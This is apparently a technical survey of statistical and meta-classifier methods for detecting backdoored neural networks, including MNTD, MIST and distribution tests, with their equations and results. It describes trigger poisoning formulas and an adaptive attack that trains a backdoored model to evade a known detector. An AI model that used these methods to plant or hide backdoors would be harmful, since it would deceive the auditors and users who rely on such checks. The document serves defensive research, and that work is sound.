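Step 3 matters most, because the KS test compares single numbers and a latent contains thousands. Suppose the encoder produces latents of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values, and the defender has 1,000 clean images and 100 suspect ones.

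| What the defender compares | Sample sizes | Number of tests | 5% threshold for each D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values pooled | 16,384,000 and 1,638,400 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| Each coordinate separately | 1,000 and 100 | 16,384 | 0.142 |
| One summary per image, such as the norm | 1,000 and 100 | 1 | 0.142 |

The norm is the length of the latent vector, the square root of the sum of its squared values. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (Bourriez, Vérine and Genovesio, 2026) uses it to test whether the latents that an image generator recovers from existing images look like pure Gaussian noise. The squared norm of such noise follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the latent has values, so the paper compares its sample with that distribution. An encoder's latents for natural photographs follow no known formula, so a backdoor detector needs the clean reference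 batch instead.

The test result applies to the whole batch, whichever numbers the defender chooses. If only ten of the 100 suspect images carry a trigger, they can change the distribution function by at most 0.1, so the norm test will usually miss them at a threshold of 0.142, however far the trigger moves the norm.

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) uses the KS test as one step in cleaning a training set. The defender trains a deliberately simple network that should memorise the trigger and generalise poorly otherwise. In each class, the defender treats the 20 images that the network classifies most confidently as suspects and the least confidently classified images as the clean sample. They then find the pixel that most influences the network's decisions on the suspects and use the KS test to compare its influence in the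 two groups. A p-value below 0.01 marks the class as potentially poisoned.

Each image contributes only one number, which avoids the worst problems of pooling. The p-value is still hard to take literally, since the two groups differ in confidence by construction and the defender chose the pixel because it mattered to the suspects. A clean class could therefore have a p-value below 0.01. Aseervatham and colleagues later paste the candidate trigger onto images from other classes and discard it if too few of them change class, which should remove many such false alarms.

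### Why clean images fail a pooled test

Suppose the defender pools the 16,384 values of one suspect image and compares them with the 16.4 million values of the reference images. The threshold is 1.358 × √(1/16,384 + 1/16,384,000), or about 0.011. If the values are roughly normal, shifting their mean by 0.027 standard deviations produces a gap that large. A dark photograph or a large area of sky could easily cause such a shift.

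The rejection is correct in a narrow sense, because the values of one photograph do have a different distribution from the values of 1,000 photographs, but it has nothing to do with a trigger. If the mean varied between clean images with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the test would reject more than four in five of them. A larger suspect batch doesn't help, because with 100 images the average differences and the threshold both shrink by a factor of about ten. This may be why the KS test in *Robust Watermarks Meet Backdoored Models* rejected both clean and triggered images.

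Pooling also breaks the assumption that the values in each sample are independent. Neighbouring values in a latent describe neighbouring parts of the same picture and tend to rise and fall together. As an extreme case, suppose every value in the small example is copied 100 times. D is still 0.5, but each sample now has 400 values, so the threshold drops to 0.096 and the p-value falls from 0.77 to less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The test now rejects, even though the copies add no information. Real latent values are less strongly correlated than exact copies, but their correlation also makes the p-value too small. If the 16,384 values of an image carried only as much information as 164 independent ones, the threshold should be about 0.11 instead of 0.011.

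### False alarms from many coordinates

Testing each coordinate separately restores independence among the values in each test, provided that the images are independent, because each image contributes only one value per test. But an encoder that outputs 512 numbers per image then requires 512 tests, and at the 5% level about 26 of them (512 × 0.05) will reject on average even when the distributions are the same. A defender who flags a batch whenever any test rejects will flag nearly every clean batch, unless the coordinates are strongly correlated.

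The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each coordinate needs a p-value of at most 0.05/512, or about 0.0001. With 1,000 clean and 100 suspect images, this raises the threshold for D from 0.142 to 0.234. For normally distributed values, the trigger would have to shift a coordinate's mean by about 0.6 standard deviations to reach the higher threshold, compared with 0.36 without the correction.

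The corrected test can never reject the null hypothesis for a single suspect image. The image's value can fall in any of 1,001 positions among the 1,000 reference values, and the most extreme outcome is that it lies above or below all of them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/1,001, or about 0.002, which is 20 times the corrected threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction and can detect a trigger that changes many coordinates slightly, which Bonferroni tends to miss. The defender sorts the 512 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most 0.05 × k/512, and flags the coordinates with the k smallest p-values. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged coordinates.

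### Distributions that match coordinate by coordinate

These tests miss some differences however large the sample is. For example, let u and v be independent standard normal variables. The latents (u, v) form a round cloud, while the latents (u, u) lie on a diagonal line. In both cases each coordinate has a standard normal distribution, so there is no difference for the coordinate tests or a pooled test to detect.

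Chacón and Najafirad (2020), in *Effect of backdoor attacks over the complexity of the latent space distribution*, use a formula that separates the two kinds of information. Any joint distribution function can be written as

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

where F₁ to Fₙ are the distribution functions of the single coordinates and C, the copula, describes how the coordinates depend on each other. In the example, C(s, t) is s × t for the cloud and the smaller of s and t for the line. The coordinate tests compare F₁ to Fₙ and ignore C.

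Chacón and Najafirad estimated both parts for the latents of two small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. They trained one on clean handwritten digits and the other on the same digits with a rectangle added to every image of one class. The entropy of the latent distribution, a measure of its spread, was around 27% higher with the rectangle. When they drew new latents from the distribution estimated for clean images in the attacked model, some of the decoded digits showed the rectangle. This is early evidence that a trigger can change how latent values depend on each other, but they compared only two models and did not measure how often such a change would reveal a backdoor.

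Comparing norms distinguishes the cloud from the line, and D would be about 0.16 in large samples. It can't distinguish (u, u) from (u, −u), which lie on opposite diagonals but have the same norms and the same coordinate distributions. Bourriez and colleagues faced a similar problem, since a latent with visible spatial structure can have the norm expected of pure noise. They therefore added a measure of how smooth small patches of the latent are, and set its threshold so that 5% of simulated noise patches exceeded it. They repeated the simulation for every latent shape.

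### Calibration with clean images

The most direct way to reduce false alarms is to measure how much clean images differ from each other. The defender keeps some clean images out of the reference batch, computes D for each of them (or for batches of the same size as the suspect batch) and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% exceed. Suppose 200 clean images have pooled D values between 0.02 and 0.15, and ten exceed 0.12. A threshold of 0.12 then gives a false positive rate of about 5%, even though the values within each image depend on each other. This threshold is more than ten times the one from the formula, so a triggered image with a D of 0.09 would now go undetected.

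The calibration images must resemble the suspect ones. If they were all taken by day, photographs taken at night may exceed the threshold even with no trigger present. The method also needs a lot of clean data, since 1,000 images make only ten separate batches of 100, too few to estimate a 5% threshold well.

A permutation test by image can work with less data. The defender mixes the reference and suspect images, randomly divides them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes D. After many repetitions, say B = 999, the p-value is

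p = (1 + number of shuffles with a D at least as large as the original) / (1 + B)

If 12 of the 999 shuffles give a D at least as large as the original, p is 13/1,000, or 0.013. The defender must shuffle whole images between the groups, because shuffling single values would destroy the dependence among values from the same image and bring back the false alarms. The defender can also use these shuffles to correct for multiple tests, by recording the largest D over all 512 coordinates in each shuffle and comparing it with the largest D in the original data. This correction accounts for the correlation between coordinates.

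Permutation does not correct for differences in image content. If every suspect image shows a night scene and every reference image a day scene, the test will reject because the two batches differ, even if none of the images contains a trigger. Even a well-calibrated test can detect only triggers that change the chosen numbers by more than ordinary variation does.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

To detect changes in dependence, the defender needs a distance between whole vectors. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a common choice. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two latents, usually

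k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical latents and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. If x and x′ are independent draws from the clean distribution and y and y′ independent draws from the suspect one,

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where E stands for the average. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, including the dependence between coordinates. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.333 between two points from the round cloud, 0.447 between two points from the diagonal line, and 0.354 between a point from each. MMD² is therefore 0.333 + 0.447 − 2 × 0.354 = 0.073. For the two opposite diagonals, which have identical norms, it is 0.228.

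MMD has no fixed threshold like 1.358, so defenders usually calibrate it with permutations by image. It also depends on σ. All latents look equally different if σ is much too small, and alike if it is much too large. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between latents. This helps less in thousands of dimensions, where distances become nearly equal and a change confined to a few coordinates can go undetected.

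Results on adversarial examples give reason for caution about using MMD to detect backdoors. *Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 detector that used MMD, and reports that a later evaluation found this detector and similar ones sensitive to the attack and the data set, and vulnerable to new attacks.

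### Pre-activation distributions

Distribution tests can also be applied to values inside a network. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (Zheng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared the values of single neurons on clean and triggered images just before the non-linear function, which often discards negative values. The two distributions were nearly the same in most neurons, but in a few the triggered images formed a second peak. Pooling all neurons would dilute this signal, so Zheng and colleagues scored each neuron separately, in one of two ways.

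A defender with the poisoned training set can use entropy to choose which neurons to remove. The normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance. Suppose 10% of the images carry a trigger that moves a neuron's mean on those images by five standard deviations. After rescaling to unit variance, the entropy of the mixture is about 1.14, against 1.42 for a normal distribution. The defender removes neurons whose entropy is unusually low for their layer (more than three standard deviations below the average on CIFAR-10).

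A defender who has only the model and some clean images can use batch normalisation, a common type of layer that stores the mean and variance of each neuron from training. If the training data contained triggered images, the stored values reflect them. The defender measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ on clean images and compares them with the stored values μ′ and σ′ using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two normal distributions:

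KL = log(σ′/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ′)²) / (2σ′²) − 1/2

In the same example, with a clean mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the stored mean is 0.5 and the stored variance is 3.25, which gives a divergence of 0.28. A neuron whose activation is unaffected by the trigger has a divergence of 0. If 1% of the images were triggered, the divergence would be 0.012. Zheng and colleagues used a default poisoning rate of 10%, so their results provide little evidence about such low rates.

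At that rate, removing neurons with a high divergence on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images, lowered the success rates of seven attacks from 94–100% to 0.6–7.0% and reduced clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Ten clean images were enough for three of the attacks. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, a trigger that imitates a reflection still succeeded on 17% of images with the entropy score and 24% with the divergence, although Zheng and colleagues write that their methods "totally remove the backdoor".

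These results are for repairing a model that the defender already believes is backdoored. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the scores distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, and a clean model can also have neurons that differ from the rest of their layer. The divergence also requires batch normalisation, which many networks do not use.

### Comparing a model update with clean updates

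*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) uses a similar comparison to judge whether a whole model is trojaned. Its method, MIST, is for a defender who has a trusted classifier and has fine-tuned it on new data that may be poisoned. Every update changes the network's internal values, so the defender first measures how much clean updates change them.

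1. Split the trusted training set in half, train a network on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this with different splits to obtain 15 pairs of networks, each from before and after a clean update.
2. Run clean test images through both networks of a pair. For each predicted class, make a histogram of the values in the last convolutional layer before the non-linear function, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Pasini and colleagues call this histogram a spectrum.
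3. Measure the distance between the two spectra for each class. With C classes, each pair gives a vector of C distances.
4. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the 15 vectors.
5. Compute the same vector x for the suspect update, and its squared Mahalanobis distance from the clean ones:

D_M² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The defender rejects the update if D_M² exceeds the 99.9th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with C degrees of freedom (29.6 for ten classes), and needs no triggered images at any step.

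The covariance matrix accounts for classes that normally change together. Suppose there are two classes whose distances have a correlation of 0.8 across clean updates. If an update raises both distances by three standard deviations, D_M² is 10.0, below the two-class threshold of 13.8. If it raises one by three standard deviations and leaves the other at its mean, D_M² is 25.0 and the defender rejects the update.

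Pasini and colleagues tested eight attacks on four data sets, with ten backdoored updates per attack and ten clean updates per data set. They then repeated the test with an extra clean update before the suspect one.

| Data set | Backdoored updates detected (of 80) | Clean updates flagged (of 10) | Detected after an extra clean update (of 80) | Flagged after an extra clean update (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
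| CIFAR-10 | 77 | 0 | 76 | 1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72 | 0 | 77 | 2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 80 | 0 | 80 | 2 |
| CelebA (faces) | 57 | 0 | 64 | 1 |

(In the published table for the second test, the column headings do not fit the accuracies. The counts above assume the order that does.)

Average accuracy was 95% in the first test and 89% in the second. The best of three earlier detectors reached 75% in the first test, but none of them had a trusted earlier version of the model. MIST did worst on the faces, where it missed 23 of 80 backdoored updates, probably because the images vary so much.

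The chi-squared threshold should produce one false alarm in 1,000 clean updates, but in the second test it produced six in 40. The formula assumes that the distances are normally distributed and that the defender knows μ and Σ exactly, but 15 pairs give only rough estimates of μ and Σ. For the 43 classes of traffic signs, a covariance matrix estimated from 15 vectors cannot be inverted without a statistical correction called shrinkage, which Pasini and colleagues apply. They attribute the false alarms to drift, because after two updates the model has moved further from its starting point than the clean pairs did. They suggest repeating the calibration whenever new clean data becomes available, which means training and fine-tuning another 15 networks.

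## Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD)

Unlike MIST, MNTD doesn't need a trusted earlier version of the suspect model or access to the model's internal values. The defender trains thousands of shadow models for the same task, some with backdoors and some without, and then trains a meta-classifier to tell the two kinds apart by their outputs. Xu and colleagues released the method in 2019 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021.

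Before MNTD, researchers had trained classifiers to analyze other neural networks, an approach known as meta neural analysis. They used it to infer a network's architecture, properties of its training data, or whether a particular record was in that data. Backdoors are harder to detect this way because the defender doesn't know the trigger, and so can't train example networks containing that backdoor.

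MNTD as published requires that the defender can send images to the suspect model and receive a probability for every class, not just the winning label. Xu and colleagues intend it for marketplaces that vet the models they offer, or for customers with too little data to train a good model.

### The pipeline

The defender proceeds in five steps.

1. Train clean shadow models on the small clean data set, each from different random starting weights.
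2. Draw random backdoor settings and train one backdoored shadow model for each.
3. Run the same few query images through every shadow model and join each model's outputs into one vector.
4. Train the meta-classifier on these vectors, and adjust the query images at the same time.
5. Send the finished queries to the suspect model and let the meta-classifier score its outputs.

Only step 5 involves the suspect model. The defender can complete the other four steps before receiving it, and can reuse their result for any number of models that perform the same task.

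### Jumbo learning

Xu and colleagues call step 2 jumbo learning. The defender doesn't try to guess the attacker's trigger, but covers a wide range of possible triggers with one formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

Here x is the clean image and x′ the triggered one. The mask m is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, so it sets the trigger's shape and position. The pattern t contains the trigger's pixel values. The transparency α determines how much of the original image shows through, so a higher α means a fainter trigger. The attacker relabels the triggered image as the target class.

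For a pixel with a brightness of 0.2 and a pattern value of 0.9, the formula gives the following results.

| Case | m | α | New brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel outside the trigger | 0 | any | 0.20 |
| Opaque patch | 1 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Semi-transparent patch | 1 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Faint blend over the whole image | 1 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

For each backdoored shadow model, the defender draws a new mask, pattern, transparency α, target class and poisoning rate. In the image experiments, the trigger covered the whole image with a probability of 20%, with α between 0.8 and 0.95. Otherwise, the trigger was a square at a random position, from 2 by 2 to 5 by 5 pixels in size. A quarter of the squares were opaque, and the rest had an α between 0.5 and 0.8. Each pattern pixel was a random number between 0 and 1. Out of 2,048 backdoored shadow models, about 410 would therefore have a blended trigger, 410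 an opaque patch and 1,230 a semi-transparent patch.

The defender then poisons the clean data. On CIFAR-10, the defender had 1,000 clean images. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the defender picks 200 of them at random, applies the trigger to copies, labels the copies as the target class and trains a shadow model on all 1,200 images.

Shadow models trained on so little data perform badly. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones reached 39.3% accuracy, compared with 61.3% for the clean models that Xu and colleagues later tested. On MNIST, the figures were 95.1% and 98.5%. The method relies on a backdoor affecting the outputs of a weak model and a better one in similar ways.

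### Queries and the meta-classifier

A meta-classifier needs an input of fixed length. MNTD uses the suspect model's outputs on k query images, joined into one vector:

R(f) = [f(x₁) ‖ f(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f(x_k)]

Xu and colleagues chose k = 10 queries and found that this choice had little effect on the results. A model with ten classes returns ten numbers per query, so 100 numbers represent the model.

The meta-classifier is a small network with two fully connected layers. It turns the vector into a single score s, and a higher score means the model is more likely to have a backdoor. Training minimises the binary cross-entropy. With q = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), the loss is −log q for a backdoored shadow model and −log(1 − q) for a clean one. A score of 2 gives a q of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the model has a backdoor and 2.13 if it doesn't.

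The choice of queries matters because a backdoored model behaves like a clean one on most images. In the invented traffic-sign network from the first section, unit 3 responds to a yellow square and raises the speed-limit score. Suppose a clean network has the same units 1 and 2 but no unit 3. Both networks give "speed limit" a probability of 13% on a clean stop sign, so this query does not distinguish them. If an image activates units 1 and 2 at 1.0 and the backdoored network's unit 3 at 0.5, the clean network would give "speed limit" 50% and the backdoored one 62%. The image does not need to contain the full trigger or look like a traffic sign.

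To find such images, Xu and colleagues use query tuning. They start with random noise and improve the queries together with the meta-classifier. The gradient of the loss L with respect to query xⱼ is a sum over all shadow models:

∂L/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ ∂L/∂fᵢ(xⱼ) · ∂fᵢ(xⱼ)/∂xⱼ

The first factor measures how the loss would change if shadow model i gave a slightly different output. The second measures how that output depends on the pixels of the query. Calculating the second factor requires the shadow model's weights, which the defender has from training it. The defender needs no gradients from the suspect model, only its outputs on the ten finished queries.

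Without tuning the queries, the AUC fell by as much as 30%. The tuned queries for MNIST contain small local patterns and don't resemble digits. Xu and colleagues suspect the patterns appear because most of the shadow models have small triggers.

MNTD requires more access to the suspect model when the input is text, because a word can't be changed slightly by following a gradient. For a task with film reviews, MNTD tuned the vectors that represent words inside the network, so the defender had to feed these vectors directly into the suspect model.

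### Training on clean models only

A simpler version skips jumbo learning. The one-class meta-classifier learns only from clean shadow models and treats a suspect model as backdoored if it looks too different from them. It gives every model a score and learns a boundary ρ that clean models should exceed. If sᵢ is the score of clean shadow model i and n the number of such models, training minimises

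½·ℓ(θ) + (1/ν)·(1/n)·Σᵢ max(0, ρ − sᵢ) − ρ

The last term pushes the boundary ρ up, and the middle term penalises clean models that score below it. If ρ = 2 and three clean models score 2.5, 2.1 and 1.4, only the third adds a penalty, which is 0.6. The constant ν sets the weight of these penalties. The term ℓ(θ) keeps the meta-classifier's weights small by penalising their size. The defender also tunes the queries here.

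This version has the advantage of requiring no guess about triggers, but its results were erratic. On records of household and business electricity use, its AUC was 94.4% for patches and 99.98% for blends. On MNIST, it was 61.6% for patches and no better than chance for blends. Its AUC for one type of backdoor was 98.8% on MNIST but at most 50% on CIFAR-10.

Xu and colleagues left the explanation to future work, but the set-up suggests two reasons. The tuned queries looked like ordinary digits, on which clean and backdoored models behave alike. The suspect models had also learned from 25 times as much data as the shadow models, so even clean suspect models differed from clean shadow models. Jumbo learning should be less affected by this difference, because its training rewards only features that separate backdoored models from clean ones.

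### The main experiments

Xu and colleagues gave the attacker a random 50% of each training set and the defender 2%. The defender used this data to train 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models. The attacker trained 256 backdoored models for each type of trigger, and 256 clean models served for comparison. The table shows the AUC on the two image data sets.

| Detector | MNIST, patch | MNIST, blend | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, blend |
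|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD with jumbo learning | 99.8% | 99.99% | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| MNTD, one-class | 61.6% | at most 50% | 64.0% | 73.8% |
| Neural Cleanse | 92.4% | 89.9% | 53.7% | 57.2% |
| STRIP | 85.1% | 66.1% | 85.6% | 81.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 56.1% | at most 50% | 88.4% | 58.6% |

Activation clustering scored between 73% and 86% in the same tests. STRIP overlays a suspect input with clean images and treats a confident prediction on the mixture as a sign of a trigger. Xu and colleagues call the comparison unfair for two adapted baselines, STRIP and spectral signatures. MNTD's average AUC was 97% over nine combinations of task and trigger, including speech, electricity and text tasks.

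These tests favoured MNTD in several ways. The attacker's patches were squares in the same range of sizes as the defender's, with random pixels and positions, and the blends had the same range of transparency. Xu and colleagues ensured that no shadow model repeated an attacker's exact settings, but random pixel values made a repeat nearly impossible anyway. The main results therefore measure how well MNTD detects new triggers from a distribution that the defender guessed almost perfectly. The attacker also poisoned at least 5% of the data, as the defender did, so the tests don't cover attackers who poison a smaller share.

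The clean models were unusually uniform too. All 256 had the same architecture, training data and settings, and differed only in their random starting weights. Clean models from different suppliers would vary more, and the meta-classifier might misclassify some of them as backdoored.

The CIFAR-10 results are the hardest to apply to current models. The tested networks had an accuracy of only about 61%, whereas the clean network of Tajalli and colleagues reached 94.7% on the same data. In *ArcGen*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) re-ran MNTD on CIFAR-10 networks with an average accuracy of about 90% and recorded an AUC of only 68% to 71% for patches, even on architectures included in the meta-classifier's training. The networks' higher accuracy may not be the only cause of the low AUC, since they used 256 clean and 256 backdoored shadow models for each of three architectures instead of 2,048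 of each for one. Still, the original paper's 92.0% is best read as a historical result for small networks with low accuracy.

In a small CIFAR-10 replication, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) found that even clean models generally scored above MNTD's threshold for a backdoor.

### Cost

On MNIST, each shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, and the meta-classifier took 125 seconds. Training the 4,096 shadow models and the meta-classifier therefore took about 14 hours, not counting the additional shadow models that Xu and colleagues trained for validation. MNTD could then check a model in 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 27 seconds for activation clustering, 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse and more than 12 minutes for STRIP.

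For a single model, MNTD is by far the slowest of these methods. It becomes faster overall than Neural Cleanse after about 860 models, and faster than activation clustering after about 1,800. A marketplace might check that many models for the same task, but a typical customer won't.

The defender can save time by training fewer shadow models. Xu and colleagues report good results with 128 clean and 128 backdoored models, which would take about 50 minutes to train, though the AUC continued to rise as they added more. Training time grows quickly with larger networks. If one shadow model took an hour, training 4,096 of them on a single graphics card would take 171 days, and a new task would require a new set.

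### Unseen shapes, goals and attack methods

Xu and colleagues also tested backdoors that the shadow models did not include. They used masks shaped like an apple, a heart, a diagonal line, a set of corners and a watermark, each with random pixel values. In other tests they changed what the trigger does, or how the backdoor gets into the network.

| Test | MNIST (AUC) | CIFAR-10 (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
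| Five new shapes | 96.7% to 99.9% | 89.4% to 97.6% |
| One altered pixel in each corner | 100% | 97.0% |
| All-to-all goal | 99.95% | 98.6% |
| Backdoor added by altering a finished model | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| Backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the model | 99.1% | 92.8% |

These results are strong. The last three rows matter most because the meta-classifier recognised all-to-all backdoors and attacks that left the training set unchanged, even though every backdoored shadow model had a single target class and was trained on poisoned data. Neural Cleanse did no better on the altered models than on all-to-all backdoors, although it reached 95.0% and 83.8% on the dormant ones.

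The new shapes are a weaker test than they appear, because the shadow models already included both smaller and larger triggers. Xu and colleagues stress that the new shapes change many pixels, whereas the triggers in jumbo learning change at most 5 by 5 pixels, but a fifth of the jumbo triggers cover the whole image. The altered and dormant models also had small square triggers.

### Unseen architectures and data

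In the main experiments, the defender knew the suspect model's architecture. Xu and colleagues tested detection without that knowledge on a larger task, telling dogs from cats in ImageNet photographs. In each round, they picked one of six common architectures for the suspect models and trained the meta-classifier on shadow models of the other five. The defender had 10% of the training data instead of 2%, because ImageNet models are harder to train.

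| Architecture of the suspect models | AUC |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 82.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 85.9% |
| MobileNet v2 | 87.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.8% |

Each figure comes from only 16 clean and 16 backdoored models, which gives a standard error of around seven percentage points. The ranking of the architectures could therefore be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain an AUC above 80% in all six rounds. The number of shadow models is unclear, because the paper gives a total of 640, but 64 for each of five architectures makes 320. Xu and colleagues expected better results with more shadow models.

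MNTD did worse in later tests by Yang and colleagues, who trained it on three architectures and tested it on three others. For patches on CIFAR-10, the AUC on the new architectures was between 52% and 58%, barely better than chance. They attribute this to differences in output between architectures. Even clean networks trained on the same images respond differently to the same queries, and a meta-classifier can't recognise kinds of difference that were not in its training. Their own detector, ArcGen, adds layers that learn to remove these differences before the final classification.

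MNTD was more robust to a change in the source of the defender's data. When Xu and colleagues replaced the defender's MNIST images with USPS digits, the AUC stayed at 98.8% for patches and 99.6% for blends. For CIFAR-10, they hand-picked ten classes from Tiny ImageNet, using rockets and camels because it has no aeroplanes or horses. The AUC fell from 92.0% to 83.4% for patches and from 95.5% to 93.8% for blends. A defender with no images from the original source can therefore still use MNTD if similar images exist.

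### Does MNTD make no assumption about the attack?

Xu and colleagues describe MNTD as a method "with no assumption on the attack strategy". The formula for jumbo learning is itself an assumption, though a broad one. Rearranging it shows what it excludes:

x′ − x = m·(1 − α)·(t − x)

Within one backdoored model, m, α and t are fixed, so the change at a pixel depends only on that pixel's value. Two images with the same brightness at a given pixel will therefore still match there after the trigger is added.

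A warp breaks this rule because a pixel's new value comes from elsewhere in the image. Suppose the warp shifts every value one pixel to the right. Two images both have a brightness of 0.5 at some pixel, but the pixel to its left is 0.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. After the warp, the pixel is 0.1 in the first image and 0.9 in the second. A fixed mask, pattern and transparency can't reproduce this, because they would give the pixel the same new value in both images.

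Jumbo learning also doesn't cover image-dependent triggers. In the Input-Aware attack, one of those in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026), both the mask and the pattern change from image to image. The formula can describe this or any other trigger if m = 1, α = 0 and t is the finished triggered image, but t then has to change with every image, and jumbo learning draws one t for each model.

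Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the jumbo learning formula doesn't cover every backdoor, and propose adding new types of trigger to the distribution as they appear. This is a sensible way to maintain the detector, but the defender must know about an attack before preparing for it. In *Prompting the Unseen*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reuse the formula in their own detector, BProm, and similarly argue that MNTD depends on exposure to varied backdoors during training. BProm looks for a particular distortion in how a backdoored network separates its classes, and needs only about 20 shadow models.

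MNTD can still detect some triggers outside the formula. The all-to-all results show that the meta-classifier learned something more general than the settings it was trained on. Yang and colleagues also tested MNTD on a trigger that adds wavy stripes to MNIST digits. The stripes change every pixel by an amount that doesn't depend on its value, so they fall just outside the formula. The AUC was 97.6% and 93.3% on two familiar architectures and between 69% and 82% on three unfamiliar ones. In this case, the unfamiliar architecture hurt detection more than the unfamiliar trigger did. But stripes are much closer to a blend than a warp is, so this result is only weak evidence about warps.

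MNTD assumes a fixed trigger pattern, a substantial poisoning rate and a known or similar architecture, though it sometimes works when one of these assumptions fails. These assumptions are still less restrictive than Neural Cleanse's assumption of a single target class.

### An attacker who knows the meta-classifier

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector it must evade. Xu and colleagues considered an attacker who has the meta-classifier's weights and the ten tuned queries. Because the whole calculation is differentiable, which is also what makes query tuning possible, the attacker can train a backdoored model both to classify images and to get a low score from the meta-classifier. The model has to look clean on only ten inputs, so it loses very little accuracy and the trigger still works.

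In a 2021 poster, Xu and colleagues put the attack's chance of evading plain MNTD at more than 99%. Defenders could protect against it by keeping the meta-classifier and queries secret, but they can't do this if anyone can download the detector.

The countermeasure, MNTD-robust, makes part of the detector unpredictable. The defender draws the meta-classifier's weights at random from a normal distribution and never trains them. Training adjusts only the queries, until the meta-classifier separates the clean shadow models from the backdoored ones. This works because the queries contain many adjustable values (30,720 in ten CIFAR-10 images), so training can fit the outputs they produce to the random weights instead of fitting the weights to the outputs.

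The defender can draw new weights for each check or each batch of models. The shadow models stay the same, so the defender only has to repeat the last stage of preparation, which is quick. An attacker who knows the procedure can still create a random meta-classifier and tune queries for it, but this meta-classifier won't match the defender's. Xu and colleagues tested this kind of attack by training a model to pass one meta-classifier and then checking it with another.

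| Task | Plain MNTD, ordinary attack | MNTD-robust, ordinary attack | MNTD-robust, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 99.8% | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| MNIST, blend | 99.99% | 99.5% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 92.0% | 97.0% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 95.5% | 84.4% | 75.6% |

Over all nine tasks, the AUC under the adaptive attack ranged from 76% to 97% and averaged 89%. This is much better than a detector that the same kind of attacker can reliably bypass. However, the protection lowers the AUC for ordinary attacks on some tasks, including a drop of 11 points for ordinary blends on CIFAR-10.

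Xu and colleagues write that the adaptive attack sometimes made backdoored models easier to detect. Their figures support this only if MNTD-robust's AUC under the adaptive attack is compared with plain MNTD's, for instance 94.8% against 92.0% for patches on CIFAR-10. MNTD-robust's AUC was lower under the adaptive attack than under ordinary attacks on all nine tasks.

The test also covers only one kind of adaptive attacker, who prepares against a single random meta-classifier. These meta-classifiers all learn from the same shadow models and may respond to similar features, so a model that passes many of them might also pass the defender's. Xu and colleagues did not test that case, and in their poster they claim only that the randomised version "achieves some robustness".

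## From a meta-classifier's score to a verdict

An AUC measures how well a detector ranks many models. An auditor usually has one model and needs a score threshold to accept or reject it. With MNTD, finding a usable threshold has proved harder than ranking models well. Classifiers that use a model's weights instead of its outputs have the same problem.

### Why a good ranking can give a bad verdict

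Suppose a meta-classifier gives three clean shadow models scores of −5, −4 and −3 and three backdoored ones scores of 3, 4 and 5. A threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. The auditor then tests six models from outside suppliers. The clean ones score 6, 7 and 8, and the backdoored ones 12, 13 and 14. The AUC is still 100%, but a threshold of 0 flags all six. An auditor who saw all six scores might notice the gap between 8 and 12, but one who had only a single score of 7 couldn't tell that it came from a clean model.

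*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the MNTD paper does not explain how to choose a threshold. The released code uses the median score of the test models. This works in the original experiments because exactly half of the test models have backdoors, so a good ranking puts the median between the clean and backdoored models. In a marketplace where 1% of models have backdoors, the same rule would still flag half of all the models.

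Qiu and colleagues replaced this threshold with the median score of the shadow models used for training, a value a real defender would know. They trained five meta-classifiers with the original code and tested each on 256 clean and 256 backdoored models. The table shows the results for patch triggers.

| Data set | Threshold (median of training models) | Median score of test models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
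| MNIST | −4.69 to −0.36 | 1.60 to 15.70 | 50.0% to 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | −3.26 to 0.03 | 2.98 to 8.57 | 50.0% to 52.3% |

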